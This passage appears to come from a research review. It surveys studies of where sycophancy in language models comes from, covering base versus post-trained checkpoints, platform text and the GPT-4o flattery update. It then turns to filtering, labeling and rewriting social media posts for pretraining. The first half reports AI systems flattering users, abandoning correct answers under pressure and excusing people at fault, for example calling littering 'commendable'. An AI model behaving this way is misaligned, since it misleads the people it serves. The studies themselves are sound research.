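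Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies) from five model families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every base model moved toward claims in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Base models and their released descendants agreed on which type of claim had more influence in 196 of 200 comparisons (ten on each of four datasets for each family). Post-training made the preferred answer's lead over the alternatives two to twenty times larger, so the firmer released models changed their answers less often even though the claims influenced them no less.

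Some of this effect isn't deference in the ordinary sense, because merely mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't indicate which answer is right, yet it moved the models at least half as far as the professor's statement did.

The pattern was different when the user simply objected. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers. They dropped no more than about 20%, except on questions where Qwen2.5 was least sure. The released models dropped more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Models already gave way after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization then reduced this tendency in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo 2. In one of the four datasets, however, base models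 also gave way on the two-option questions.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, covered a wider range of behavior with three benchmarks. They used the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, part of ELEPHANT, and SycEval, where the score is the share of attempts in which a user talks the model out of a correct answer and into a wrong one. All scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

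| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.7 |
| Opinion matching | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion matching | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| Opinion matching | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
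| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 74.0 |

On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training. Preference optimization raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence against the common view that preference optimization is the main cause of sycophancy. Human preferences could still contribute, because many of the fine-tuning examples were written by other models that had been through preference training.

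Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The effect of pretraining text has to be judged from the base models' scores, which were measured before fine-tuning. Social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points from the base model to the fine-tuned one. Opinion matching was already well above 50% in the base models, but it also rose after pretraining. The base models had the highest scores only on SycEval.

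In the ELEPHANT results on open-ended requests for advice, the base models offered emotional validation in 22% to 30% of their answers, compared with 19% for people. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 65% to 84%. Many of the base models' answers were incoherent, and the rate among the coherent ones was 37% to 47%, so the increase from fine-tuning is smaller than it first appears but still large. But the base models already accepted the user's premise in 80% to 86% of answers, compared with 63% for people, so this habit seems to come mostly from pretraining.

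Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked at individual questions as well as averages. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models, 504 of them from pretraining, on 240 short moral stories. In one, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured

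yielding = rate of changed verdicts after disagreement − rate after the neutral remark.

Most of the model lines already yielded before post-training, and yielding then rose in some and fell in others. The median change from base model to final model was 0.11. But post-training largely determined which stories a model yielded on. After controlling for how each model behaved without pressure, the base model's pattern across the stories explained a median of only 3% of the remaining variation in the final model's pattern. For the six assistants examined most closely, the pattern at the checkpoint after preference optimization explained 85% to 98%.

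Two assistants built on the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, responded very differently to the peanut story. When the user disagreed, the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while for Meta's own assistant it rose only from 49% to 60%. So even if platform text made a base model more likely to yield in general, it might have little influence on which topics the finished assistant yields on.

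### Why the studies disagree about base models

Yao and colleagues report that base models mostly keep their answers, while Yang and colleagues report that base models abandon correct answers more than half the time. The results probably differ mainly because of what the user says. In SycEval, the user always names a wrong answer rather than just objecting, and sometimes backs it with claimed expertise, an argument or an invented citation. Half of these messages come before the question, so they test whether a model defers to a claim, not whether it abandons an answer it has already given.

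Yao and colleagues' results can be compared directly with Yang and colleagues' on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which is the starting point for Tülu 3. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, this model dropped at most about 20% of its correct answers after a bare objection, but it switched about half the time when the user named another answer. Yang and colleagues' figure of 59% for the same model is close to the second result, so the two studies agree fairly well when the objections are comparable.

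Base models also change their answers for no apparent reason. In Huang and Cai's test, OLMo 3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark near the end of the first stage of pretraining. SycEval has no neutral remark for comparison, so some of what it counts as sycophancy in base models may be inconsistency.

Huang and Cai did subtract this background rate and still found that many base models changed their answers, even when the challenge included no argument. In their study, though, the model had to defend a verdict the researchers had written for it, which it may abandon more easily than one it chose itself. They also used moral stories instead of exam questions and tested many more models.

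The training data of a "base" model also matters, because developers now often add question-and-answer examples late in pretraining. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps of such data entering the mix. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning. These cases suggest that a base model can become sycophantic from text that resembles an assistant's conversations, even without text from Reddit or Instagram. The small K2-Horizon model doesn't fit this pattern, since it yielded from its first available checkpoint. Huang and Cai also caution that they couldn't isolate the cause of any of these changes.

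### Is platform text itself sycophantic?

Yang and colleagues tried to trace sycophancy to particular training datasets. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates sycophantic from independent answers, much like the persona vectors of the previous section. They then ran samples of training text through the model and measured how far each one pointed in this direction. Zero is the average for all the training text they sampled from that model's pipeline:

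| Text | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preference optimization | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Reddit replies with more votes | −0.114 | −0.155 | −0.142 |
| Reddit replies with fewer votes | −0.120 | −0.165 | −0.149 |

The Reddit replies come from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of posts that each have two replies, one of which received more votes. The replies scored lower than the post-training data in all three models, and lower than the average pretraining text. Another dataset, which judging by its name appears to contain flashcards made from Reddit posts, had the lowest score of the 54 datasets that the researchers ran through OLMo 3.

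These scores are weak evidence that Reddit makes models less sycophantic. People wrote the replies, but models wrote most of the post-training answers, so part of the gap may be due to style. Flashcards are little evidence of how people talk to each other. The pretraining samples consisted of filtered web pages, mathematics, scientific documents and Wikipedia, with no separate set of social media posts. For Tülu 3, these samples were only a substitute for the pretraining data of the underlying Llama model, which Meta hasn't released.

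The direction is also a crude measure of sycophancy. Some of the highest-scoring datasets were mathematics problems about people such as "Mr. Johnson", which have little to do with flattery. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring text often contained named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased". Amplifying the direction still made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic in open-ended answers, but it had almost no effect on OLMo 3 at the layer they used for scoring.

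Comparing replies to the same post avoids most of the problem with style. Replies with more votes scored 0.006 to 0.010 higher than those with fewer, depending on the model, and the more popular reply had the higher score in only 52% to 53% of pairs. The gap between preferred and rejected answers in the ordinary preference datasets was 0.020 to 0.025. So Reddit's voters may favor more sycophantic replies, but only weakly.

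ELEPHANT provides a more direct comparison, because it has people's answers to the same requests for advice:

| Behavior | People | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 22% | 76% |
| Indirect language | 20% | 87% |
| Suggestions that leave the situation unchanged | 17% | 53% |
| Accepting the user's premise | 60% | 90% |

A model that imitated these answers would be far less sycophantic than any of the assistants. Only some of the answers came from social media, since Cheng and colleagues took them from several earlier studies of advice, including one on professional advice columnists.

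Cheng and colleagues' second dataset consists of 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault. One poster had left bags of trash hanging from a branch in a park without bins. The top comment said that visitors should take their trash home, whereas GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the eight models' replies sided with the poster in 42% of cases.

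This forum exists to pass judgment, so its bluntness isn't typical of social media. Strangers are also freer to be harsh than friends are. Cheng and colleagues point out that earlier research found the forum too lenient, while other critics consider it too harsh. Still, the forum shows that social media text includes a lot of writing that would teach a model to criticize the person asking.

### The case for an effect

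On Instagram, people who follow a singer are more likely than others to comment on the singer's photos, and most of them say something nice. Members of a political group or a fan forum also tend to agree with one another already. If a platform shows people the posts that get the most reactions, posts that have received approval can attract more of it. A model trained on these exchanges would learn that the usual reply to a statement is approval.

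A larger share of fan comments in the training data could make a model more agreeable by default. Suppose 80% of replies in fan groups agree with the post above them, compared with 40% in debate forums. If the context shows which kind of site a reply comes from, the model should predict agreement at those rates. If it doesn't, the model should predict the average, which is 60% when the training data contain equal numbers of replies from both and 70% when three quarters come from fan groups.

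This is close to Perez and colleagues' explanation for opinion matching, and it could account for some of the agreement in base models. But a conversation with an assistant looks little like one in a fan group, so the model has plenty of clues to tell them apart. The calculation also assumes the model treats the user as another member of the group.

The argument is weaker for the other kinds of sycophancy. A base model could learn to trust a professor more than an unreliable stranger from almost any text. Comment threads are unlikely to teach a model to give in, because people often argue back when they meet a blunt objection online. That would fit Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers after a blunt objection. Fan comments could plausibly encourage emotional validation, but validation increased most with supervised fine-tuning.

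Experiments on tweets don't support a general shift toward agreement either. In Xing and colleagues' study, short, popular tweets lowered agreeableness scores relative to the control tweets, although none of the tests measured sycophancy.

### Llama 4 and the effect of post-training

Llama 4 Scout seems a natural test case because Meta trained it partly on Facebook and Instagram posts, but the results are mixed. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to The Decoder, a model labeled "Llama-17B" approved of users' actions most often, 55 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. That model is probably Scout, since Cheng and colleagues had used the same label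 for Scout in *ELEPHANT*.

But Scout didn't stand out in the first version of ELEPHANT. Its average on the advice questions was about the same as those of two Llama 3 models, two Mistral models and GPT-4o. When asked for a one-word verdict on the Reddit posts, Scout excused 34% of the people at fault, compared with 65% for Llama 3 8B and 44% for Llama 3.3 70B. In longer answers, it excused 49%, more than Llama 3 8B and the same as Llama 3.3 70B. These models also differ in size, design and post-training, so we can't infer much about the effect of Facebook posts from either the high score or the ordinary ones.

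Llama 4 Maverick is even weaker evidence because Meta made more than one version. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. If the LMArena version flattered its users, the extra tuning is a likely cause. Votes like these can reward a model for being pleasant, and Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred answers in existing preference datasets contained more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones.

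OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o in the same month, when users complained that an update had made ChatGPT absurdly flattering. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), OpenAI said it had trained the model too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened other training signals that had kept flattery in check. The company restored an earlier version within days. User feedback can therefore make a model sycophantic without any change to the posts in its pretraining data.

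A proper test needs models that differ only in the amount and kind of platform text in their pretraining. Some would get fan comments and others arguments or advice threads, since different kinds of text could push a model in opposite directions. Each kind would be tested with and without near-copies. Researchers would measure all four kinds of sycophancy before and after post-training. The tests should include a neutral remark, as Huang and Cai's did, so that researchers don't mistake an inconsistent model for a sycophantic one.

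## Is it better to filter, label or rewrite social text than to repeat it?

A developer with a huge number of posts but little better text, such as encyclopedias and textbooks, can train on the better text several times. The alternatives are to select the most useful posts, label each text with its source, or have another model rewrite the text. At ordinary training budgets, repeating good text a few times probably works better than adding unselected posts. Labels and rewriting may improve on repetition, but nearly all the tests used web pages.

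### When strict filtering wins

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared RefinedWeb, a loosely filtered set of web pages, with DCLM-Baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb's documents that a quality classifier rated highest. Training on DCLM-Baseline ten times takes the same compute as training on RefinedWeb once. The ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline gave a better average on 22 tasks than the single epoch on RefinedWeb, in runs of up to 252 billion tokens with a 12.6-billion-parameter model.

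The strictly filtered set came out ahead only with stronger weight decay. At the usual setting, the largest model scored 0.489 after ten epochs. Doubling the weight decay raised this to 0.523. One epoch on ten times as much strictly filtered text gave 0.550. The better documents lost value with repetition about as quickly as the others, but they were more valuable to begin with.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models on each version for as long as more training helped. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. The filter that removed documents with many repeated lines or phrases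 wasn't the best choice at any level of compute.

The two studies mostly agree once you account for the length of training. Fang and colleagues' model went through the larger set only once. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters needed about ten epochs on 10 billion unfiltered tokens to beat the best result from the RefinedWeb filter. That filter keeps 13% of the text, so a run of the same length would repeat the filtered text 77 times. Filtering therefore works better when a developer has enough compute for about one pass over everything, but not when there is enough to keep training on the filtered text until it stops helping. For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would become the better choice near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for frontier pretraining.

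The researchers also found that models with 330 million parameters did better when web pages with their words in random order were added to the training data, as long as training was long enough. But the benefit disappeared for the first token of a document, which has no preceding text to show whether the words are scrambled. Comments could cause a similar problem because they are so short that a large share of their tokens have little preceding text to show what kind of document they belong to.

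These results provide little evidence about near-identical comments because a tiny random sample of the web contains few copies, as Mohri and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only dense models.

### A formula for quality and repetition

Between one strict set and no filter at all, a developer can repeat the best text often and weaker text less. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, offer a formula for choosing the proportions. They sorted web pages into six quality bands, with the best 5% in band 0 and the next 15% in band 1, and estimated how much information a model gains from a mixture:

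information = Σ f_d × M_d × log K × (1 − e^(−λR_d/log K)).

For band d, M_d is the number of unique tokens used and R_d is how often the model sees them. K is the total number of training tokens. λ is larger for larger models, so repeated text stops helping them sooner. The quality weight f_d was e^(−0.922d), so each lower band has about 60% less information per token than the one above it. Predicted loss falls as information rises.

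The researchers fitted the formula to models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and used it to predict results for models with up to 7 billion. The average error was 0.15%. These are some of the mixtures it recommends when a developer has 500 billion tokens to choose from, with the implied number of repeats in brackets:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Best 5% | Next 15% | Next 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
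| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% (9.1) | 23% (0.9) | 1% |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% (19.8) | 49% (6.6) | 1% |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% (6.6) | 44% (1.8) | under 1% |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% (15.8) | 39% (5.2) | 21% (2.1) |

More varied text works better for longer training and larger models, but even the last mixture uses almost nothing from the bottom 60%. Sedova and colleagues saw the same shift when text was scarce. The top 5% of pages worked best in short runs, but a broader selection did better after about 5 billion training tokens.

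The formula probably recommends repeating the best text too much. Liu and colleagues required each band to have at least as large a share as the one below it. In the longer runs the top two shares are almost equal, which suggests that the top band's share would have been smaller without this rule. The formula also assumes that repeated text can become less useful but never harmful. A score designed for web pages may also misjudge posts, since a useful answer about a broken boiler can be full of spelling mistakes.

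### Preparing Reddit text

Open corpora give some idea of how developers select posts. *Dolma* includes only long Reddit posts with at least three net votes, using filters adapted from an earlier Reddit dataset. Its curators set a lower minimum length for opening posts than for comments because the opening posts they read seemed better. They avoided comments with few votes partly because these tend to be deep in a thread or to provoke angry exchanges. They also dropped posts that authors or moderators had deleted, anything marked as adult, and everything from 26,123 banned or explicit forums.

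Because Reddit posts are short, the curators also deleted any post that contained personal information, whereas on web pages they replaced an occasional email address or phone number with a placeholder.

In their format test, which used models with 1.2 billion parameters, separate posts did better than two kinds of joined thread. One kind combined the comments into a dialogue but left the opening post separate, and the other put the whole thread into one document. The result is useful evidence for long Reddit posts, but it may not apply to a comment like "so true", which means almost nothing without the post above it.

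A vote threshold may also work less well on other platforms. A three-vote threshold on Reddit is low and removes ignored comments. But Xing and colleagues found that training on highly popular tweets harmed reasoning more than training on tweets with no reactions.

### Junk facts and source labels

A developer can label weak text instead of deleting it. The case for labeling rests partly on *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of biographical fact the models stored per parameter. Useful biographies, each appearing 100 times, made up one eighth of the training tokens, and the rest was junk.

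In one version, the junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, who rarely appeared more than once. This reduced the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by up to a factor of 20. Even after 300 exposures to the useful biographies, the model stored only a third as much as it had after 100 exposures without junk. When the junk instead covered only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no measurable damage.

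Varied trivia may be a bigger problem in platform text than formulaic comments. A model soon learns a stock greeting, so further copies would mostly waste compute. But it can never finish learning an endless stream of one-off details about strangers' lunches and train delays, which would compete with useful facts. Removing duplicates would leave this trivia in place.

The result doesn't show that repetition is generally harmless. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, the damage peaked at intermediate numbers of repeats, and a thousand biographies that fill seven eighths of a training run are repeated far more often than that.

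Adding a special token before every useful biography undid much of the harm from varied junk. At 100 exposures, the loss of capacity shrank from as much as 20-fold to twofold. At 300 exposures, the model stored as much as it had from 100 exposures without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a web address could serve the same purpose in ordinary pretraining.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labeling on real web pages. They put a site name such as en.wikipedia.org before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tasks. A model trained without site names needed 240 billion tokens to match it.

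The unlabeled final phase was necessary. Without it, the model scored 28.8 on a set of difficult science questions presented without a site name, compared with 42.7 for an ordinary model. Scrambled site names worked as well as readable ones, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source.

Labels can also influence which habits a model uses. When Gao and colleagues put a trivia site's address before common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9, compared with 53.6 with 4chan's address. Starting from Wikipedia's address made its writing less toxic. A label might therefore help confine a commenter's tone to prompts that look like a comment section, though none of these experiments tested a post-trained assistant.

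Later tests show that the kind of label matters:

- *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a similar saving from full web addresses, with 60 billion tokens doing the work of 100 billion, but no benefit from quality scores or topic labels.
- *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained, and that combining them with addresses adds nothing.
- *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were reading when the prompt was short.

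For a platform owner, this suggests labeling posts by group or forum, since "facebook.com" on every post would not separate a plumbing group from a fan page. Labels also add proportionally more to short text. A five-token label makes a 500-token page 1% longer but a 30-token tweet 17% longer. A developer could reduce this overhead by placing several comments from one group under a single label, although joined threads did worse in Dolma's test.

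### Rewriting instead of repeating

Another option is to show a model the same facts in different words. The technical report on *Kimi K2* (2025), a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares this directly with repetition. The developers continued training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Epochs | Correct answers |
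|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

About 70% of the gain came from replacing the original with a single rewritten version and training on it ten times, so variety accounts for the smaller part. The rewritten version may have stated facts more clearly or in a form closer to the questions. The developers rewrote each large collection at most twice for the final model, and list factual errors and unintended toxicity among the unsolved problems.

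Adding more rewritten versions of a document eventually stops helping. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model trained on 200 million tokens of web text reached a loss of 3.55 when the text was repeated with strong regularization. Adding rewritten versions lowered the loss to 3.41, but the gain leveled off at about 32 versions of each document. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that using more varied rewriting instructions stops helping at around 20 billion tokens.

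Rewritten text also works poorly on its own, perhaps because models write less varied text than people do. *DataOrchestra* (2026) tested two existing rewriting methods on models with 500 million parameters and found poor results when the models trained only on rewritten text. Replacing half of that text with well-chosen original text made both methods better than training on the original text alone. Using randomly chosen originals instead was less reliable.

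In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) estimated the best share of rewritten text in training data. They used educational web pages and versions rewritten as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists or mathematical explanations. For predicting general text, the best share of rewritten tokens grew with compute and reached 32% in their largest runs. For mathematics and code it was 100%, probably because the rewriting model had trained on better examples of both.

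In another experiment, rewriting helped even though it could add no outside knowledge. The rewriting model was the same size as the model being trained and had trained only on the same 5 billion tokens. Repeating the original text made a 3-billion-parameter model worse after three epochs, but with rewritten versions added to the training data, the model did better than in the best run on the original text alone.

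The mixture also made models better at predicting social media text, measured in bits per byte (lower is better):

| Test text | Original pages only | 32% rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 |
| Tweets | 2.591 | 2.453 |
| Gab | 1.719 | 1.579 |
| 4chan | 1.162 | 1.023 |

These results show that a model can get better at predicting informal text without training on more of it. They don't test rewriting posts, because the models were trained on educational pages.

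Rewriting is harder to justify for short comments than for long posts, because a model can turn a long answer about gearboxes into a clear explanation but can't make "gorgeous @anna @ben" informative without inventing something. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes REWIRE, which rewrites pages a filter would discard and mixes them with better text, with consistent gains. Long but messy posts might benefit in the same way. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes making 21.6 billion tokens of question-and-answer flashcards from Reddit and using 5.9 billion of them late in training.

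Rewriting a thread as flashcards removes most of its tone, which helps only if the developer doesn't want that tone. Rewriting may also spread personal details, as paraphrased biographies did in Wei and colleagues' experiments, so the developer should remove private information first.

### A worked choice for a trillion tokens of posts

Suppose a company has one trillion tokens of posts and wants to train a dense model with 20 billion parameters on two trillion tokens. The best plan depends on how much better text it has and how much a post is worth. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

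- The company has 500 billion tokens of better text or, in a harder case, 100 billion.
- Removing copies, very short posts and weak posts leaves 100 billion tokens.
- A token from these selected posts is worth 0.40 of a token of better text, and one from the unsorted posts is worth 0.16 on average. Those are the values that InfoLaw gives to the second and third quality bands of web pages, relative to the first. Nobody has measured them for posts.
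- The company uses each post at most once and fills the rest of the run with better text.
- Repeats lose value according to Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 formula, with an R* of 15 or the less optimistic 7.75. The formula ignores harm from overfitting.

The table gives the value of each plan in billions of new tokens of better text:

| Plan | 500 billion better tokens, R* = 15 | 100 billion, R* = 15 | 100 billion, R* = 7.75 |
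|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat better text only | 1,860 | 1,177 | 808 |
| Add the selected posts | 1,817 | 1,188 | 839 |
| Add all the posts | 1,144 | 937 | 792 |

With 500 billion tokens of better text, the company would repeat it four times, and the fourth epoch is still worth far more than most posts. Adding the selected posts lowers the total value by about 2%, a small loss if the company wants its model to handle informal language. With only 100 billion tokens, the company would repeat the better text 20 times, and the selected posts are worth including even for general performance.

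Adding every post is the worst plan in all three columns if an unsorted post token is worth the assumed 0.16. To match repetition alone, it would have to be worth 0.88 in the first column, 0.40 in the second and 0.18 in the third. The third figure is so close to 0.16 that either plan could be better in that column. Mohri and colleagues' case for keeping everything doesn't apply here, because this run has only enough compute for two passes over the posts, even if it trained on nothing else.

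Rewriting could replace some of the repeats. Roberts and colleagues count about six operations per parameter for each token in training, and about four per parameter of the rewriting model for each token in rewriting. Using a 2-billion-parameter model to produce 600 billion tokens of rewritten text would add about 2% to the run's compute. In the harder case, that would provide six new versions of each good document and reduce the number of times the original appears in training from 19 to 13.

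The company should therefore rewrite some of its better text. If it wants informal language or has little other text, it should also keep the selected posts and label them by group until the final phase of training. Before discarding the other 900 billion tokens, it could test their assumed value by training small models on data in which unsorted posts replace the last repeat of the better text. Those tests should measure tone and memorization as well as loss, because the table covers neither.
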